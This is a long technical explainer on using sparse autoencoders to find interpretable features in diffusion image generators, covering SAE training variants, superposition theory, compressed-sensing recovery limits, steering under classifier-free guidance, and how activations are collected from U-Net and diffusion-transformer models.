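# Sparse autoencoders for finding features in image generators, and their limits when activations are dense

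## How diffusion image generators and sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers developed the method on language models, where many of the directions match things a person can name. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a direction in GPT-2 that responds to profanity and another that responds to text inside quotation marks. Since 2024 researchers have also applied SAEs to diffusion models, the networks behind most text-to-image systems. They hope each direction will stand for one concept, such as a tiger's stripes or the framing of a portrait, which a user could then look up, strengthen or remove. That depends on how image generators arrange their internal activity, and there is reason to think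 it is often less sparse than the method requires.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, set out the usual recipe. Take a training image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets how noisy the mixture is, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus 0.87 times the noise. The network predicts the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and training minimises the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \epsilon\|^2$.

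Generation runs the process backwards from pure noise. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in its input and a sampler subtracts part of it. The slightly cleaner result goes back into the same network with a lower $t$. Rearranging the formula above gives a direct estimate of $x_0$, but that estimate is blurry when the input is almost pure noise, because a network that minimises squared error predicts an average over all the images compatible with its input. Samplers therefore take many small steps. Peebles and Xie used 250 when they measured image quality, and 50 is common.

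Most current models denoise a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate autoencoder that shrinks an image to a small grid, which they call the "latent", and can expand it again with little visible loss. They then trained the diffusion model on these grids. In the version Peebles and Xie used, a 256×256 colour image becomes a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position, 48 times fewer numbers than the original.

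Suppose the prompt is "a black raven on a tree stump". The sampler starts by filling the 32×32 grid with random numbers. Early steps settle coarse structure, such as where the bird and the stump go, and later steps refine detail. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies for this pattern. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the grid into pixels.

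The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the words into a list of vectors, and the layer computes a key and a value from each of them. From the image side it computes a query at every position. The formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

so each position receives a weighted average of the text values, with most weight on the words whose keys best match its query. If the query at some position matches the key for "raven", that position takes in mostly the value for "raven". The prompt can therefore have quite different effects at different places in one image.

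Many samplers also exaggerate the prompt's influence, a technique called classifier-free guidance. They run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and extrapolate from the second prediction through the first:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

With $s = 1$ this is ordinary sampling, and larger values of $s$ usually give better images.

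The timestep takes a different route. A small subnetwork converts $t$ into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for every channel (a channel is one coordinate of the vector at a position), and the main network applies them after normalising that vector:

$$\hat z = (1+\gamma)\,\text{LayerNorm}(z) + \beta$$

Peebles and Xie call this adaptive layer normalisation and note that, unlike cross-attention, it must apply the same function at every position. Two textbooks differ on how the older Stable Diffusion networks use the timestep. *Generative Models* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion 1 as only adding a timestep vector inside its residual blocks, while *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a scale and shift there as well. In both accounts, the timestep acts in the same way across the whole image.

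### Where activations can be read

An SAE decomposes activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each position. Nearly all the activations that researchers have studied in image generators come from two architectures.

The older one is the U-Net, the network in Stable Diffusion 1 and its larger successor SDXL. Its down-sampling path shrinks the grid in stages, a bottleneck processes the smallest version, and an up-sampling path expands it again. Transformer blocks sit at some of these stages, and they contain the cross-attention layers. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, count 11 such blocks in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. Each one updates its input by addition:

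$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \mathcal{T}(D^{\text{in}}, c)_{ij}$$

where $i,j$ is the grid position and $\mathcal{T}$ is everything the block computes. The running vector $D_{ij}$, which each block reads and adds to, is the residual stream.

The diffusion transformer, which Peebles and Xie introduced, cuts the compressed image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes all the tokens through a stack of identical blocks, without the shrinking and expanding. A 32×32 grid cut into 2×2 patches gives 256 tokens. In the largest model of the original paper, each token is a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes through 28 blocks. Diffusion transformers also multiply each block's output by a gate before adding it to the residual stream. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) writes the update in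 block $k$ as $z^{k+1} = z^k + \alpha_k D_k(z^k,t)$, where the timestep and the prompt or class label set the gate $\alpha_k$ as well as the scale and shift. PixArt, SD3, Flux and SANA are all diffusion transformers.

A researcher can record the residual stream after a block, which also carries what earlier blocks wrote into it, or only the update that the block adds. Surkov and colleagues recorded updates at the four U-Net blocks whose removal changed the picture most. Each of those blocks works on a 16×16 grid, so one image in one step yields 256 activations per block, each with 1,280 numbers. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the residual stream of two diffusion transformers.

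A 50-step run produces 50 successive activations at each position in a given layer. Yeung and colleagues treat these as a single trajectory and sample it at six of the steps to keep its size manageable.

Distilled models generate images in fewer denoising steps. SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL using the method in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023). A copy of the large model learns to make an image in one to four steps, and is trained both to match the frozen original and to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. SANA-Sprint, according to *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026), combines similar adversarial training with consistency distillation, which teaches a network to map any point on a denoising path directly to the path's endpoint. One-step models are convenient for SAE work because they have only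 one activation per position and layer, so there is no variation across denoising steps to account for.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers into a code $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually several times $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. In the version that Gao and colleagues take as their baseline,

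$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned centre, which starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the set of these directions is called the dictionary. In the second formula, the rebuilt activation is the centre plus a weighted sum of these directions.

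The word "latent" has three meanings in the work discussed here. In diffusion work it means the compressed image, Gao and colleagues use it for a unit of the SAE's code, and Surkov and colleagues use it for the activation that the SAE decomposes. Below, a *feature* is one unit of an SAE's code, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. A *factor* is a variable that the generator itself may be representing, whether or not any feature matches it.

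Reconstruction alone is not enough, because when $n$ is larger than $d$, the SAE can rebuild $x$ exactly in infinitely many ways. The SAE must also keep most entries of $z$ at zero, which assumes that only a few factors are present in any one activation. There are three common ways to enforce this sparsity.

The oldest adds a penalty on the sum of the code's entries, the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

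A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes every active feature too weak, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature with a decoder direction of length 1 is active, the value of $z$ that minimises the loss is $\lambda/2$ below the value that gives the best reconstruction. The length of the decoder directions also has to stay fixed, because otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the code and stretching the directions.

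TopK drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error only, keeping the $k$ largest entries of the code and setting the others to zero. The experimenter therefore chooses the number of active features directly, and no penalty shrinks their values. In the tests of Gao and colleagues on language models, TopK reconstructed better than the L1 version at equal sparsity, and the margin grew with the size of the SAE. Its weakness is that it gives every activation exactly $k$ features, whether the image patch shows blank sky or a face. BatchTopK, which Yeung and colleagues use, instead keeps the largest entries across a batch, so the number of features can vary between activations as long as it averages $k$.

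JumpReLU keeps an entry unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and zeroes it otherwise, so $J_\theta(x) = x$ for $x > \theta$ and 0 elsewhere. The number of active features can therefore differ from one activation to the next. Optimisation is harder because the output jumps at $\theta$, so training has to use an approximate gradient to adjust the threshold.

### A worked example in two dimensions

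Let activations have only two numbers and let the SAE have three features, with decoder directions of length 1 spaced evenly round a circle:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

In this example, the biases are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, which is how Gao and colleagues start training. For the activation $x = (-0.9,\,1.8)$, the encoder computes the dot product with each direction and gets −0.90, 2.01 and −1.11. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the second value, so the code is $(0,\,2.01,\,0)$. The decoder multiplies $d_2$ by 2.01 and returns $\hat x = (-1.00,\,1.74)$. The squared error is 0.015, compared with a squared length of 4.05 for $x$. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 would give the same code. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ would shrink the 2.01 to 1.81, making the rebuilt vector about a tenth too short.

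Three directions fit into two dimensions here only because one factor was present. Suppose two are present, each with strength 1, so that $x = d_1 + d_2 = (0.5,\,0.87)$. The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With $k = 2$ the SAE picks the right features but gives both half their true strength, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ point partly against each other. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct these strengths but make the one in the previous example wrong. If all three factors are present with equal strength, the directions sum to zero, so the activation doesn't show that any of them is present. A space of 1,280 dimensions has far more room for directions that barely overlap, but the interference still grows with the number of factors present at once.

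### Dead features and the usual measures

Training a large SAE tends to leave many features that never fire, partly because of the shape of the activations. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead once it has stayed at zero for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. A dead feature gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so it cannot recover by itself.

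Their remedy for dead features, which most later work on image generators also uses, is an auxiliary loss. The SAE's reconstruction of $x$ leaves an error $e = x - \hat x$. The method uses only the dead features with the largest values before the cut-off (typically 512 of them) to compute a reconstruction $\hat e$ of this error, and adds $\|e - \hat e\|_2^2$ to the loss with a weight of typically 1/32. This gives the dead features a gradient towards reconstructing what the other features missed. Combined with initialising the encoder parallel to the decoder, the auxiliary loss reduced the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Surkov and colleagues, who used 5,120 features per block on SDXL Turbo, had no dead features at the end of training.

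Besides the share of dead features, papers report the average number of active features, written $L_0$, which under TopK is simply $k$. They also report how well the SAE reconstructs, most often as explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat x\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar x\|^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score moves with both size and sparsity. On one of the U-Net blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, 5,120 features explained 67.8% of the variance with $k = 5$ and 78.8% with $k = 20$. At $k = 10$, 640 features reached 62.8% and 5,120 reached 73.7%.

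A high explained variance is weak evidence that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could assign every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. The same can happen when $k$ is too large. In the two-dimensional example, any vector is a sum of two of the three directions with positive weights, so an SAE with $k = 2$ can reach an explained variance of 1 on pure noise. Comparisons of explained variance are informative only between SAEs with similar $n$ and $k$ on the same activations.

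### Steering

To steer a model is to change an activation along a decoder direction while the model runs, and so change its output. Surkov and colleagues add the direction $\mathbf{f}$ of a chosen feature to a block's update,

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}$$

where $A_{ij}$ sets the strength at each grid position. It can be zero outside a region that the user has painted, and negative to suppress a feature. They add the vector to the original activation and do not pass the activation through the SAE first, because the SAE's reconstruction error would alter the image as well. Xu and colleagues express the strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, which makes settings comparable across models.

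Steering along one direction also changes the features whose directions overlap with it. Adding $1.5\,d_1$ to the first activation of the worked example gives $(0.6,\,1.8)$. The encoder's dot product with $d_1$ rises from −0.90 to 0.60, as intended, but its dot product with $d_2$ also changes, falling from 2.01 to 1.26.

With guidance, the effect of an edit depends on which runs receive it. If the same edit goes into both the prompted and unprompted runs and shifts each noise prediction by about $\delta$, the shifts cancel inside the bracket of the guidance formula and the result moves by only about $\delta$. Editing only the prompted run moves it by about $s\delta$. Adding the direction in the prompted run and subtracting it in the unprompted run moves it by roughly $(2s-1)\delta$, or $9\delta$ at $s = 5$. Surkov and colleagues' results on SDXL fit this arithmetic. A feature for tiger texture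 had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, even at double strength. It worked when they added it only to the prompted run, and worked best when they also subtracted it from the unprompted run. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default, so the plain formula is enough there.

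## Sparse autoencoders in language models and the assumptions they rest on

An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations from a few features. The further claim that these features match variables the network itself uses rests on a theory of how networks store information. Researchers developed this theory on toy networks and first tested it at length on language models.

### More factors than dimensions

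Some neurons in a network respond to a single recognisable concept, but many, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

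Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain polysemantic neurons with two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, every factor has a fixed direction $w_i$ in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the factors present, each multiplied by its strength $z_i$:

$$x = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

The hypothesis requires only that activations depend linearly on the factors. A factor can be a complicated function of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. The main argument for the hypothesis is that a layer consists mostly of dot products followed by a simple nonlinearity, so a neuron can detect a factor in one step if that factor lies along a direction. A factor stored in some other way would take several layers to detect.

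The superposition hypothesis adds that networks store more factors than they have dimensions. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. The cost is interference. If the directions have length 1 and the network reads factor $i$ by taking the dot product with $w_i$, it gets

$$w_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

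The second term is cross-talk from the other factors present. When few are present, the sum has few terms and the network can usually tolerate the cross-talk.

Elhage and colleagues showed superposition arising in a very small network that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$ dimensions and then reconstructs them as $\hat z = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W z + b)$. The inputs are synthetic factors, each of which is zero with a set probability, and the loss weights some factors more heavily than others. With five factors and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the factors were zero. When all were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more factors than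 dimensions. The ReLU makes superposition possible here because it sets negative cross-talk between factors to zero, and a negative bias $b$ can remove small positive cross-talk as well.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all factors equally important and classifies the outcomes by how many of the $n$ factors the network represents. The directions of up to $m$ factors can be perpendicular. With more than $m$, directions must overlap, and some factors are still left out unless the network represents all $n$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the overlap as distortion that a network incurs in exchange for capacity.

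The pentagon also shows how the scheme can fail when two factors are present at once. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a single factor of strength 1 produces readings of 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU and a small negative bias remove all of these. But if two factors that are not neighbours are present, each with strength 1, their sum is 0.62 times the direction that lies between them. This activation is identical to the one produced by the middle factor alone at strength 0.62, so a method that prefers sparse explanations will choose the middle factor even though it is absent.

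Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks would carry over to real ones.

### Undoing the mixture

If activations are sums of this kind, finding the factors means estimating both their directions and their strengths from a large sample of activations, a problem known as dictionary learning. Even when the directions are known, many sets of strengths, or codes, give the same activation, so a sparsity assumption is needed to choose one. Compressed sensing theory covers when this choice is correct.

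Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a simple example of why sparsity helps. If two factors are always both present in varying amounts, the activations fill a region of a plane. Rotating the two axes together describes that region equally well, so the original factors can't be identified from the data. If most activations contain only one of the two factors, most points lie along two lines. Axes along those lines need only one number for each of these points, while most rotated pairs need two, so the original factors can be identified.

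Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for this problem but chose the SAE, partly because it is weak. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general, and a network is certainly not performing it in a single layer. A very powerful method applied to the activations could therefore recover factors that the network itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder has roughly the same form as one of the network's own layers, so it should have about the same power to extract factors.

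They had also tried to avoid the problem by training language models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts that word perfectly but guesses among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron that mixes contexts. An SAE minimises squared error instead, which they argue avoids this incentive.

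### The first language-model dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues ran their main experiment on a one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens of text, about the simplest language model that nobody understood well. It has a single block of 512 neurons after its attention block. They collected 8 billion activations of these neurons and trained SAEs on them with the L1 penalty, at sizes from 512 features (1× the number of neurons) to 131,072 (256×). Most of their analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 features, 168 of which never fired in 100 million examples.

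One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% for the weakest activations and 98% for the strong ones. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic after a list of numbers. No single neuron behaved similarly. In a second transformer that differed only in its random initialization, an SAE found a counterpart whose activity correlated with the original at 0.91.

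The researchers acknowledge that the Arabic feature was a favourable case. To judge typical features, one of them scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which was which, using both weak and strong activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but the only judge was one of the researchers. Automated scoring also favoured features over neurons. Given a feature's description, a language model guessed which words the feature would promote with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance.

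When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the layer's real activations, the transformer kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With the largest SAE, which had 32 times as many features, it kept 94.5%.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether these results would hold for a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%, so the largest SAE had only about 12 million features in use.

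Many of the features they examined were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. The best-known fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature fires on many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variables and division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most of them do not simply duplicate single neurons.

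These experiments give good evidence that some SAE features pick out things the model uses, since changing those features changes the output in the expected way. They are much weaker evidence that a dictionary is complete. Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether features capture the model's computation. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their SAE of 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4.

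### Six assumptions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) expresses most of the assumptions behind SAEs in one formula, $f(x) = A\,z(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$. $A$ is a fixed, well-behaved matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries, all of them positive. The formula contains six separate assumptions, each of which fails in a different way.

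The most basic assumption is that every factor is a direction, with one number for how strongly it is present. The hue of a dress doesn't fit this assumption, because hues run in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. If a network stores hue as a circle, an SAE can still cover it with several features that each respond to part of the circle, but someone who reads those features one at a time will see a handful of seemingly unrelated colours and miss that together they represent hue.

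SAEs also assume that features add, so stripes should shift the activation by the same vector on a tiger as on a shirt. If the network stores striped tigers in some other way, the SAE needs a feature for each combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. They note that it may be simpler to describe such features as one family indexed by word and context. But the model may treat them as separate factors, and we cannot tell from a list of SAE features which description is right.

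SAEs assume that only a few factors are active at once. When many are, cross-talk builds up and different sets of factors give nearly the same activation, as in the pentagon example. If nearly all factors vary on nearly every input, Zhao's rotation argument applies and sparsity no longer favours the true axes. Training still forces an SAE to return a code with $k$ features, so a sparse code is not evidence that the factors were sparse.

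The fourth assumption, that directions are nearly orthogonal, is already doubtful for language models. If two factors have similar directions, they are hard to tell apart, and a small SAE will use one feature for both. Bricken and colleagues saw features split as the dictionary grew. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. They conjecture that the true factors come in tight clusters, and that a large dictionary separates factors that a small one combines. If so, dictionary size matters less than one might fear, but a feature in a small dictionary may blend several factors, and the directions within a cluster are far from orthogonal.

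An SAE's coefficients are also non-negative, or almost always so under TopK. This suits a factor that is either absent or present to some degree, such as a beak, better than it suits brightness, which can be above or below average. To represent brightness, the SAE needs two features with opposite directions, and someone reading the dictionary has to notice that they describe one variable. Which values are negative also depends on the centre that the SAE subtracts from each activation, so a badly placed centre can make a one-sided factor look two-sided. Steering often uses negative coefficients anyway. Templeton and colleagues set their programming-error feature to minus five times its maximum, a value the SAE itself never produces, and the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault were not there. The negative side of the direction evidently also represents something the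 model uses.

Finally, the method assumes that one fixed dictionary works for all inputs. The Golden Gate feature gives this some support, because the same direction works across languages and even for images. The assumption is less likely to hold in a diffusion model, where the same layer processes almost pure noise early in a run and an almost finished picture at the end. If the direction for fur changes along the way, an SAE trained on all the steps has to learn either several features for fur or one that averages them.

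Even if all six assumptions hold, an SAE cannot separate factors that always occur together. Suppose that whenever the factor for a beak has strength $z$, the factor for feathers has the same strength. Their joint contribution is

$$z\,w_1 + z\,w_2 = z\,(w_1 + w_2)$$

which is one coefficient times one direction. The activations contain nothing that would show there were two. As Zhao points out, no unsupervised method that only reconstructs activations can reliably recover them without further assumptions.

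Factors that often occur together also cause trouble, because an SAE can represent them more sparsely by merging them into one feature. Let two factors have perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1, and let both have strength 1. With separate features, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. One merged feature, with a direction of length 1 halfway between them, rebuilds the same activation with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Under TopK, merging frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. An SAE can therefore learn a single beak-and-feathers feature even if some images show beaks without feathers, provided those images are rare enough. That feature would look sensible to a person, who might never suspect that the model treats the two separately.

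### How sparse is sparse enough

A classical result in compressed sensing says how few factors must be present for the sparsest code to be the true one. It uses the coherence of the dictionary, the largest overlap between any two of its directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j} |w_i\cdot w_j|$$

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active entries, gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. Take the direction with the largest weight and scale the sum so that this weight is 1. The dot product of this direction with the whole sum must be zero as well. It gets 1 from the direction itself, and the other $2k-1$ terms can cancel at most $(2k-1)\mu$ of that. If $(2k-1)\mu$ is below 1, the cancellation is impossible and the two codes cannot both exist. Rearranged, the condition is

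$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

For the pentagon, $\mu$ is 0.81 and the right-hand side is 1.12, so the guarantee applies only when one factor is active at a time, which is consistent with the failure with two factors.

For a realistic size, take the 18,432 features that Xu and colleagues trained on activations of 1,152 numbers from a diffusion transformer. However one arranges $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least the Welch bound:

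$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{17{,}280}{1{,}152 \times 18{,}431}} \approx 0.0285$$

The condition then becomes $k < 18.03$, so the guarantee covers at most 18 active factors, whereas Xu and colleagues used $k = 64$. Even 18 is optimistic, because it requires the directions to be perfectly arranged. If 18,432 directions were drawn at random, the closest pair would overlap by about 0.17, and the guarantee would cover only three active factors. If a dictionary contains two related features that overlap by 0.5, the guarantee covers only one active factor.

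This is a worst-case bound, so exceeding it doesn't mean that recovery fails. It covers even the set of factors that is hardest to recover, which real inputs rarely contain. For directions drawn at random, a standard estimate is that about $2k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover a typical sparse code exactly by convex optimisation. With $k = 64$ and $n = 18{,}432$, that is about 725, well below the 1,152 available. The estimate reaches 1,152 at about $k = 113$.

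An SAE's encoder computes one dot product per feature, adds a bias and applies a cut-off, rather than solving an optimisation problem for every activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of dimensions need only grow in proportion to $k$ if any efficient algorithm can be used to recover the factors, but must grow essentially as $k^2$ if a linear map has to read out each one. Adding a bias and a nonlinearity after the map does not help much. The constants in these growth rates are unspecified, so they don't give a limit for any particular SAE, but they suggest that the generous estimate above overstates what an encoder can do.

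A rough calculation shows how $k$, the number of factors present, affects a single-step encoder. Suppose there are 18,432 factors, each with a random direction in 1,152 dimensions, and that those present have strength 1. The encoder reads each factor by taking a dot product with its direction. The cross-talk on a reading is then typically about $\sqrt{k/1152}$, and the highest false reading among the roughly 18,000 absent factors is about four times that.

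| Factors present | Typical cross-talk | Highest reading on an absent factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 1.67 |

Readings for the factors that are present average 1, with some variation from cross-talk. With 18 present, nearly all of their readings are above 0.75, and a cut-off at 0.6 separates them cleanly from the rest. With 64 present, the two groups overlap, and a TopK encoder with $k = 64$ would select about ten absent factors. With 200, the strongest readings would often belong to absent factors. A trained encoder can do somewhat better if its weights cancel common cross-talk, but real factors differ in strength, and the weak ones become undetectable first.

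Any such comparison is also limited because the classical results assume a known dictionary, as Zhao notes, whereas an SAE must learn its dictionary from the same activations. In addition, the experimenter chooses $k$. An SAE with $k = 64$ may be applied to activations with ten factors or a thousand, and its reconstruction error alone is not enough to tell which.

Raising $k$ to match an activation that contains many features doesn't solve the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, where activations have 768 numbers, several measures of feature quality improved as $k$ rose but got worse at $k = 512$, when many features fired on a large share of all tokens. With so many features active, training does little to favor one set of directions over another, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

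### What "dense" means

Papers often describe SAEs as turning dense activations into sparse codes. "Dense" here means only that nearly all of the 1,152 numbers in an activation are non-zero. This is normal, because even a single factor makes every number non-zero if its direction has a component along every neuron. SAEs are designed to handle this case, so a histogram showing that most neurons are active doesn't indicate whether an SAE will work.

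Three other kinds of density do cause trouble. First, an activation can contain a large constant offset, an average vector that is present whatever the image shows and can be much larger than the part that varies. Second, an SAE can learn dense features, which fire on most inputs and so don't indicate anything specific. Third, the network can use a dense code, in which so many factors are active at once that no dictionary can describe the activation accurately with only a few entries.

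## Training a sparse autoencoder on an image generator's activations

Researchers train an SAE on an image generator in the same steps as on a language model. They choose a layer, run the model on many inputs, store the activations and train the SAE until it reconstructs them well. The details differ at almost every step, and denoising adds a problem that doesn't arise with text, because the same layer processes the same patch many times at different noise levels.

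The first attempts date from 2024. In *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues applied SAEs to the U-Net's bottleneck, which diffusion researchers call h-space. They found that changing one unit of the code at a single denoising step could meaningfully change the image. *Revelio* (2024) reports that TopK autoencoders helped isolate single visual properties at different depths of several diffusion models. Surkov and colleagues (2024) give a full training procedure in their study of SDXL Turbo.

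### Collecting the activations

Researchers usually choose a layer by disabling it and looking at how the images change. Surkov and colleagues removed the updates from SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks one at a time and compared the resulting images for five prompts. They kept four blocks, named down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1 after their places in the U-Net. Removing down.2.1 disrupted the whole composition, and removing up.0.1 took away most of the colour and texture. In Flux-schnell, a diffusion transformer, they chose layer 18 because its activations were larger than those of other layers and because removing, copying or steering them had strong effects. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) avoided the choice by training a separate SAE on each of PixArt's 28 layers. Results from layers chosen for their visible effect may not hold for the layers left out.

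Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo for one step on each of 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a large set of machine-written image captions. Each image has 256 grid positions, so this gave 384 million activations per block, which would fill nearly a terabyte at two bytes per number. Flux has a finer 64×64 grid and longer activations of 3,072 numbers, so for Flux they ran a million prompts and kept a random tenth of the positions.

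Storing activations takes much more space when the model takes many steps. Yeung and colleagues generated 50,000 training images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 50 steps each. Even for a single layer with an 8×8 grid, the activations from all 50 steps came to about 409 GiB, compared with 48 GiB for the six steps whose activations they used.

Huang and colleagues collected activations with less computation by using 80,000 captioned photographs. They compressed each photograph, added noise to a chosen level and passed the result through PixArt once, which gives an activation at any timestep without running the earlier steps. However, the model's own unfinished images may contain errors that no photograph has, so an SAE trained on photographs may fit less well during actual generation.

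### How the data differ from text

Unlike neighbouring words in a sentence, neighbouring patches of an image often show the same thing, such as sky or fur, so the 384 million activations from SDXL Turbo are far from independent. One image with a large plain background adds many near-copies of the same vector. To reduce this repetition, Huang and colleagues tried training on a random sixteenth of the patches in each image. On images outside the training set, the average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions rose from 0.935 to 0.962. The mean squared error barely changed, from 0.0123 to 0.0126, so the reconstructions matched the activations' directions more closely but were no closer overall.

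Activations also contain information about a patch's position. SDXL Turbo has no explicit encoding of grid position, but Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict it from the residual stream entering each of the four blocks, with 95.6% to 99.4% accuracy on held-out data. An SAE that treats all positions alike may therefore use some of its features to represent position.

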